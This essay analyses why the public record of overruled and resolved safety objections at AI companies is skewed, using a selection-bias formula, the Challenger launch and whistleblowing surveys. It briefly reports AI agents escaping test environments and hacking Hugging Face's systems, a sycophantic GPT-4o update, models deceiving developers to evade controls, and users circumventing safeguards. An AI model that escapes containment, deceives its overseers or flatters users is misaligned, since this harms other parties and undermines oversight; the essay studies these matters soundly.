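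A jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. In August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). According to the final judgment (New Mexico Courts, 2026), the jury decided the consumer claims and the judge decided mainly whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Neither had to determine who had rejected parental controls for chatbots.

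### California's complaint against OpenAI

A regulator can demand a company's records without waiting for a leak, but the company may hand over very little. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face's systems and similar incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their test environment and interfered with other computers. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and asks a court to make it change its practices. The suit concerns OpenAI's internal experiments rather than a launch.

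California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

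Like most complaints, this one is made on information and belief, but the attorney general's office knows first-hand what OpenAI told it, and OpenAI had nothing to gain by exaggerating. It is therefore reasonable to accept the figure, though it is unclear what was counted. The state's lawyers chose the phrase "lost control", which could cover anything from an agent that briefly opened a forbidden website to one that broke into another company's systems.

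Bonta's lawyers also write that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If an employee noticed the signs and asked for the tests to stop, and a manager refused, that would be an overruled objection, but the lawyers' wording also allows for the possibility that nobody noticed. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The lawyers also quote a warning by current and former employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but that warning is about the pace of AI development in general and does not show that anyone objected to these tests.

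The complaint attributes the breach to a culture that put growth before safety. Internal messages would be the best evidence for this, but Bonta's office does not seem to have received many. The office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Employees who objected would normally have written to colleagues, so the absence of dissent from this material is not evidence that the staff agreed.

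*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports. His quoted remarks do not address the figure of 80 or the contents of OpenAI's answers.

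Timing may explain part of the disagreement. According to Xinhua, Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before it sued. Companies often negotiate for longer than that over what a subpoena covers, so a limited response doesn't prove that OpenAI had objections to hide. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get internal messages, because a judge will supervise what each side must hand over.

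### What reporting and audit laws will add

New state laws will produce some records without a lawsuit. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

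SB 53's definition of an incident limits what the authorities will learn. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 or more incidents in Bonta's complaint may therefore not have been reportable. The public will learn even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

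None of these reporting duties is aimed at internal disagreement. If a reviewer recommends a delay, the chief executive launches anyway and nothing goes wrong, the company has no incident to report. If the launch causes a serious accident, the company must describe the accident but need not mention the reviewer. SB 53's anonymous channel for employees could bring the reviewer's warning to the directors, though not to the public.

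Audits look more promising. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own framework would probably ask for the internal group's recommendation and the executive's decision. OpenAI should have both on file, so the auditor could discover that its leaders had rejected the group's advice. But the Preparedness Framework allows this, so the auditor might conclude that OpenAI had complied and have no reason to mention the disagreement. Audits should be better at finding sidelined objections, because an auditor can see from the file that a report is missing or that a review is dated after the launch, and either is a breach of procedure.

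### Two readings of the Challenger launch

Even investigators with an almost complete archive can disagree about what it means. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended in a conference call with NASA not launching if the seals were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued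 against launching, but the managers reversed the recommendation without them. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers. Its 1986 report found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging and "contrary to the views of its engineers in order to accommodate a major customer". By this account, Thiokol's managers overruled the objection, which was then sidelined because nobody passed it on to NASA's top officials.

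*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, draws on NASA's engineering records and the transcripts of the investigators' interviews. Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule, but she found otherwise. For example, managers had repeatedly "waived" a requirement concerning the joint. A waiver at NASA was a formal procedure with its own paperwork and review, but after the accident the word sounded as if managers had ignored the requirement.

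Vaughan traced the history of the seals from the 1970s. Engineers, including Thiokol's, had found unexpected damage after several flights, analysed it and concluded each time that the risk was acceptable. Each decision made the next instance of damage look more normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. On the final evening, the managers asked for the quantitative evidence NASA always demanded. The engineers could not provide it, partly because they had also seen damage after a warm flight. The managers who kept the dispute from their superiors believed they had settled it at the proper level. In her view, they made a terrible mistake while following accepted rules.

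Much of the difference comes from where each account begins. The commission started with the explosion and looked for the warnings that preceded it. Vaughan tried to interpret each decision using only the information people had when they made it. This is difficult because knowing an outcome changes how likely it seems, an effect called hindsight bias.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some people nothing about the result and told others that one of the four outcomes had occurred, varying which one. People who were not told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, compared with about 57 per cent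 among those told that the British had won. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from about 21 to 38 per cent among people told that the Gurkhas had won. Since the effect appeared even for false outcomes, the participants cannot simply have been recognising what had happened.

Fischhoff also found that people who knew an outcome rated different details of the description as relevant, which suggests that a reader of an archive will pick out the messages that fit the outcome. When he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability, so someone who is aware of the bias can't remove it just by trying.

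The Challenger data show how strong the effect of hindsight can be. The commission compared all the earlier flights for which it had seal temperatures. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. The pattern looks obvious once someone sets out the numbers this way, but nobody did so during the conference call. The engineers' case therefore looks clearer now than it sounded that evening. That does not excuse everyone, because the information was available at the time.

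The same caution applies to the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. If testers had made similar remarks about updates that caused no trouble, it might have been reasonable to discount this one. Ignoring it was a much worse mistake if they had never made such a remark before. The remark seems prophetic now because the update failed, but judging whether it should have stood out at the time would require the testers' comments on the other updates.

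Vaughan's reading has serious critics, including the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that she had used culture to explain what should be explained by power. In his account, managers wanted to launch, engineers did not, and the managers had the authority to decide. Testimony to the commission supports this. Boisjoly and others said that NASA normally expected contractors to prove that a launch was safe, but that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. If they were right, the managers had reversed one of their most important rules. Vaughan replied that NASA always demanded strong data from anyone who wanted to overturn an accepted position. However, some of her evidence came from interviews after the accident, when managers had a strong reason to say they had followed procedure.

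Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years when everyone, including the engineers, learned to live with damaged seals than about the final evening, when the engineers had stopped accepting the damage and said so. She and the commission disagree about why Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers that evening, but her account does not change the fact that the managers knew of the objections.

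## Objections that were settled out of sight

The Challenger commission could see how strongly cold affected the seals because it also counted the flights on which they had survived. People who study safety objections at AI companies rarely have equivalent data. They can read about objections that led to a leak, a resignation or a lawsuit, but hardly ever about those that led to a fix. This creates selection bias, in which the visible cases differ systematically from the hidden ones. It can make companies seem more willing to overrule their staff than they are, while also hiding many of the objections they did overrule.

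### Why a resolved objection leaves so little trace

Suppose an engineer asks for two more weeks to repair a filter, her manager agrees, and the product is released late with the filter repaired. She has no reason to resign or call a journalist, and no customer has an injury to sue over. Companies seldom publicize faults they fixed before release, and outsiders won't notice the delay if the company never announced the original date. An engineer who drops her objection after seeing new test results leaves even less evidence, because she can report only that she was worried for a few days.

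Mira Murati reportedly delayed earlier launches for OpenAI's safety teams, over the objections of its commercial teams. These cases would count as resolved safety objections, but Kahn and colleagues don't name the models and mention the delays only as background to her refusal over GPT-4o.

The few resolved objections known in more detail became public in a similar way. Murati's insistence on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo came out in a lawsuit about OpenAI's nonprofit status. The press learned of the opposition to ChatGPT's adult mode while OpenAI still intended to launch it. If OpenAI had dropped the feature the day after its advisers objected, the press might not have reported their objections.

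### How far the public record can mislead

Let *q* be the share of all objections that a company overrules, *a* the chance that an overruled objection becomes public, and *b* the chance that a resolved one does. For simplicity, assume that every objection ends in one of these two ways. The overruled share among the public cases is then

*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

Here *qa* is the proportion of all objections that are both overruled and public, and (1 − *q*)*b* is the proportion that are both resolved and public.

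A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Employees raise 1,000 objections, and the company overrules 200 of them, so *q* is 20 per cent. One in four of the overruled objections (50) and one in a hundred of the 800 resolved objections (8) become public. The company overruled its staff in 50 of these 58 public cases, or 86 per cent. A newspaper reader could easily conclude that it nearly always does so, although it resolves four out of five objections.

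Dividing the odds among the public cases by *a*/*b* recovers the true odds that the company overruled an objection. The ratio *a*/*b* is how many times more likely an overruled objection is to become public than one that wasn't overruled. In the example, the public odds are 50 to 8, or 6.25 to 1.

| If an overruled objection is this many times likelier to become public | The true odds are | The company overrules |
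|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 to 1 | about 56% of objections |
| 25 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 16 | about 6% |

The same 58 news stories would fit a company that overrules most objections and one that overrules about one in seventeen.

The real record is too small for anything but a rough calculation. Counting generously, at least five objections since 2023 look overruled: the request for more time to test GPT-4o, the doubts about o1, the risk review of Google's Bard, the testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the request for parental controls at Meta. At least three look resolved: the objections to adult mode, to skipping the GPT-4 Turbo review, and to Meta's romantic chatbots that portrayed minors. By that count, 63 per cent were overruled. If overruled objections were five times more likely to become public, the true share would be 25 per cent, and if they were 25 times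 more likely, about 6 per cent. These figures pool three companies and include several cases that rest on one source, so they are too weak to quote as estimates. But they show how much the result depends on *a*/*b*, which nobody seems to have measured at an AI company.

The formula also leaves out that some overruled objections are more likely than others to become public, because journalists and lawyers look for earlier warnings after someone is hurt. Suppose that 20 of the 200 overruled objections in the example correctly predicted some harm, and that 14 of those became public, along with 36 of the 180 where nothing happened. The total is still 50, but the objector was right in 28 per cent of the public cases and in only 10 per cent of all the overruled ones. Readers who saw only the public cases would think the objectors were right nearly three times as often as they were.

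Resolved objections can't easily correct that impression, because if a fix works and the harm doesn't happen, it is very hard to tell whether the objector prevented an accident or delayed a safe product.

### Overruled objections that nobody hears about

In the invented example, 150 of the 200 overruled objections never become public. The public count of 50 is therefore a minimum, but the share of public objections that were overruled, 86 per cent, is far higher than the share for all objections. A critic who says that companies overrule their staff more often than anyone knows may be right, and so may a defender who says that companies usually listen, because the critic is talking about the number of overruled objections and the defender about their share.

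Multiplying the count by four would not correct it, because the one-in-four chance is made up. The real chance has probably also changed over time. Until May 2024, for instance, OpenAI's non-disparagement terms gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet, so a comparison of leaks before and after that date would partly measure the change in those terms.

The count also leaves out worries that nobody voiced. In the Ethics and Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 69 per cent of American employees who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, the highest figure since the organisation began its research. If staff at AI companies kept quiet as often as these employees did, there would be about 450 unvoiced objections for every 1,000 voiced. The comparison is loose, because launching a risky model is often legal and because safety staff are paid to raise problems,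 which ought to make speaking up easier. But 44 per cent of the respondents asked about retaliation said they had suffered it for reporting, twice the figure for 2013.

Worries that staff never voice aren't counted in *q*, so they can make a company look better. If managers scare staff out of raising objections they would have overruled, the share of objections they overrule falls, even though nothing has become safer.

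Skipping a review can also keep people from objecting at the proper time, as happened to the Deployment Safety Board's members when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the board had approved it. Sidelined objections don't fit the formula either, because nobody decided on them. They could form a third group with its own chance of becoming public, but that chance is probably low, since an unanswered request has fewer witnesses than one an executive refuses in a meeting.

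Objections can also come too late. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), an ethics brief by the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, summarises survey data from the Ethics and Compliance Initiative in which 70 per cent of those who observed misconduct reported it within a week and another 15 per cent waited up to a month. OpenAI fitted its Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into a single week, so a tester who took eight days to decide to speak would have done so after the tests had ended.

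### Who is missing, and why leaks cannot rank companies

Most of the people who describe overruled objections have left the company or are talking to a journalist without permission. Employees who stayed and are content seldom appear in these accounts. Kahn and colleagues did hear from a few at OpenAI who hoped for less conflict now that some coworkers were leaving. They considered those coworkers too academic, or so worried about safety that they were reluctant to ever release a product.

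These employees had an interest in OpenAI's success, and their dislike of cautious colleagues does not prove those colleagues wrong. But they may have watched the same disputes and thought that management had answered the objections well. People who objected, heard the reply and changed their minds would be best placed to confirm this, but they are probably the hardest to find, because they have neither a grievance nor a reason to defend the company in public.

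Whole companies can also be missing from the public evidence. The number of overruled objections that become public depends on how many objections employees raise, what share the company overrules, and how likely each overruled objection is to be disclosed. Three invented companies show the effect of varying these factors.

| Company | Objections raised | Share overruled | Number overruled | Chance that each becomes public | Public cases |
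|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20% | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| B | 100 | 60% | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| C | 5 | 80% | 4 | 25% | 1 |

A ranking by public cases would put A last for safety and C first, even though A overrules the smallest share of its objections. C looks good mainly because hardly anyone there objects. A real company could plausibly be in C's position. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three members, and a team that small can't raise many objections, however reckless a launch is.

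OpenAI dominates the public record, but its objections would also be more likely than other companies' to get out. A co-founder sued it and obtained internal messages. Senior colleagues of its chief executive collected screenshots for the directors who later dismissed him, and bereaved families have sued over ChatGPT. Nearly half of its safety researchers resigned within about six months in 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, and each became a possible source with less to lose. OpenAI also grew from fewer than 800 employees to almost 1,800 in about ten months, so more people could object to a launch.

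Explaining away the whole record like this would be too generous to OpenAI, because some of these things may be consequences of how it treated objections. Researchers may have resigned because executives had overruled them, and directors who trusted the chief executive's reports on safety reviews would have had less reason to dismiss him. The record is good evidence about particular events at OpenAI, but poor evidence about whether OpenAI behaves worse than Anthropic, Google or xAI.

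Anthropic has become a listed company, which gives its shareholders a reason to sue if a safety problem hurts the share price. If more overruled objections at Anthropic then come to light, the cause could be the lawsuits rather than a change in how the company behaves.

### Three delays that might be resolved objections

If resolved objections are common, some should be visible as late or limited launches. But companies often postpone ordinary software too, and they can easily attribute a delay to caution. A delay is good evidence of a resolved objection only if someone inside the company asked for it beforehand and the company then made the change that person had requested.

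OpenAI's voice assistant is the weakest candidate. The company demonstrated it with GPT-4o in May 2024 and planned to give it to a small group of paying customers in late June. On 25 June it said it needed another month "to reach our bar to launch", according to Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024). It said it was improving the model's ability to refuse certain content, working on the user experience, and preparing its computers to serve millions of people. Only the first of these reasons is clearly about safety. A Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post attributed the delay to the need to handle requests "safely and effectively", but it drew on the same statement, so it doesn't show which reason mattered most.

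Some indirect evidence supports a safety motive. Outside testing of GPT-4o continued until late June, and the testers may have found something that delayed the voice feature. But they did not work for OpenAI, so a bad result from them would not in itself be an internal objection. No employee is known to have asked for the extra month.

The case for OpenAI's open-weight model is a little better. Anyone can download and run such a model without the company's help, so the company can't withdraw it if it proves dangerous. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release a week before it was due, to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Aidan Clark, who helped to lead research at OpenAI, wrote "This one can't be deprecated". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been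 Delayed Again* quotes Altman giving the same reason, that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

That reason applies to any open-weight model, and OpenAI must have known it when it set the date. Something may have changed in the final week, such as a test result or a colleague's warning, but neither Altman nor Clark mentioned such a change. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had introduced its model Kimi K2 that same week. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison.

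An earlier delay makes OpenAI's explanation more believable. When Altman first postponed this model, in June, he said the company had found "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). A company that presented every delay as caution would probably have done so then too, so it is reasonable to believe that safety tests were at least part of the reason in July. It is not known whether anyone had to argue for the tests.

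Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented of the three. In tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, says that the company therefore gave it only to a small number of partners, for use in cyber defence. Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had not required the restriction. Because the restriction was voluntary, it is a more impressive sign of caution but harder to trace to any procedure in which an employee might have objected.

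The restriction probably cost Anthropic money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had had models of this class since February and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June. Amodei was answering a critic and had good reason to stress the sacrifice, but the system card had recorded the restriction six months earlier, so he did not invent it for the argument.

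It is much less certain that an internal objection caused the limited release. When Anthropic explains the decision in the system card, it refers to test findings and not to a disagreement. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* relays a Bloomberg report that the executives themselves were alarmed by what the model could do. If they were, nobody needed to object. On that account, the limited release shows that Anthropic's leaders will hold a model back when they see the danger, but not what they do when only their staff see it.

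The decision to end the restriction raises the same questions as the decision to impose it. Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, in June, and Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, attributed the release to greater confidence in its safeguards. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests a possible commercial motive. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious roll-out may have been justified, but reports that users apparently got around the new safeguards soon after the release. If an employee had warned in May that the safeguards were not ready, that would be an overruled objection. No source reports such a warning, but it is quite possible that one objection to the model was resolved in April and another was overruled in June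 without anyone outside the company hearing of either.

Withholding a model from customers also doesn't resolve objections to its release inside the company. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review that it had never required before. The decision six weeks later to keep the model from the public would not have addressed any researcher's objection that one day was too short.

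### Objections reported before the decision

One way to avoid selection bias is to record objections before anyone knows how they will be resolved. A news report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, comes close to this. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

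As of late November 2026, the companies had neither overruled nor resolved these objections. This makes them unusually valuable, because a reader can write down now what the employees wanted and check in a year what happened, without relying on anyone's memory of a warning. The sample is still biased, because people who trust their executives have less reason to talk to a reporter. Mills also does not give the number of sources at each company.

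Anthropic may also have resolved an objection. A spokesperson said the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model, the first and longest stage of its training, to allow more security work. Anthropic mentioned this while answering a critical article, much as Murati's earlier delays came up in a story about her refusal. Again, it is unclear whether an employee had asked for the delay.

### What other industries can tell us about *a* and *b*

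Surveys of ordinary workplaces avoid part of the problem because they include employees whose complaints never made news. They can also detect improvement, which leaks almost never do. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce* (2013) found that misconduct had fallen for the third survey in a row, to the lowest level the organisation had measured. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) found that the share of employees worldwide who had observed misconduct had risen from 60 to 65 per cent since 2020.

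People who report misconduct most often tell their supervisor. In figures summarised in a brief by the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, 44 per cent did so, while 27 per cent told another manager, 25 per cent an ethics or compliance department and 24 per cent human resources. The percentages add up to 120, so some people told more than one. All four channels are inside the organisation, and telling a supervisor or another manager may involve only a conversation. The brief gives no figure for people who went to a journalist or a regulator, so *a* and *b* can't be calculated from it. The figures do suggest that even a complete file from an ethics department would miss most objections.

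*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the largest study of formal reporting systems, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Very few of those reports can have reached a newspaper. But 55 per cent were about personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination. Only 8 per cent were about workplace safety, a category that covers hazards to staff, not to customers.

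Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises an earlier version of the work, in which companies whose reporting systems were one standard deviation busier (a typical difference between companies) had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. The professors think managers who hear about a problem early can deal with it before anyone sues. If they are right, a company with many recorded objections may be safer than one with few.

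One reason for caution is that the busier systems tended to belong to older, more profitable companies, which may be better run in other ways. Another is that the data came from NAVEX, which sells such systems. The study's point about low numbers is easier to accept. NAVEX found that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling its employees that the system exists. In a 2014 survey it cites, nearly 30 per cent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

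The CLS Blue Sky Blog summary reports no evidence that companies with busier internal reporting systems had more complaints to regulators, which is the most relevant result for the selection formula. If internal reports regularly led to outside complaints, busier companies should have had more of them. The result fits a low value of *b*, but it would also fit low values of both *a* and *b*. The formula depends on the ratio between them, and a ratio of 25 is still no better supported than 5 or 100. The professors had data on how companies closed each report. Matching those outcomes with later lawsuits and press coverage could provide an estimate of the ratio for ordinary misconduct, though the ratio might be quite different for AI launches, which attract far more journalists than expense disputes do.

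### Records that would reveal the denominator

Calculating the share of safety objections that were overruled requires the total number raised, whatever their outcome. AI companies already have much of this information. OpenAI promises in its framework to record each Safety Advisory Group decision and the reasons for it. Anthropic asks for internal feedback on its experts' findings before its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement. That feedback, with dates and replies, would show who disagreed and what happened next. In its risk report on Mythos, Anthropic also commits to asking internal and outside reviewers whether its redactions are appropriate, so there should be a written record if any of them think it is hiding too much.

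None of these files is complete. OpenAI's covers only catastrophic risks, and a conversation with a supervisor may appear in none of them. Launch calendars would help fill the gap, because a planned date that moved points to a delay even if nobody outside the company knew of the plan. The anonymous channels that California's SB 53 requires could add a count of formal warnings. Only a survey would reach people who never spoke up. An anonymous one covering all technical staff, including those happy in their jobs, could ask whether they had ever wanted a launch to wait, whether they had said so, and what answer they got.

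Companies have reasons not to publish reports from their internal reporting systems. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see such a system as a "digital paper trail" that a court could later demand. Welch told Financial Advisor that publishing such reports would be ideal, but he did not know if it would ever happen. A company that expected to publish its numbers might also discourage staff from recording objections, or record trivial ones that were easy to grant.

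An outside auditor could avoid some of this by choosing launches at random and reading the whole file on each, without publishing names or technical details. The sample would not have to be large. If an auditor drew 50 objections at random and found that the company had overruled 10, the true share would probably lie between about 11 and 33 per cent. That range excludes both 6 per cent and 56 per cent, which each fit the same invented set of news stories.
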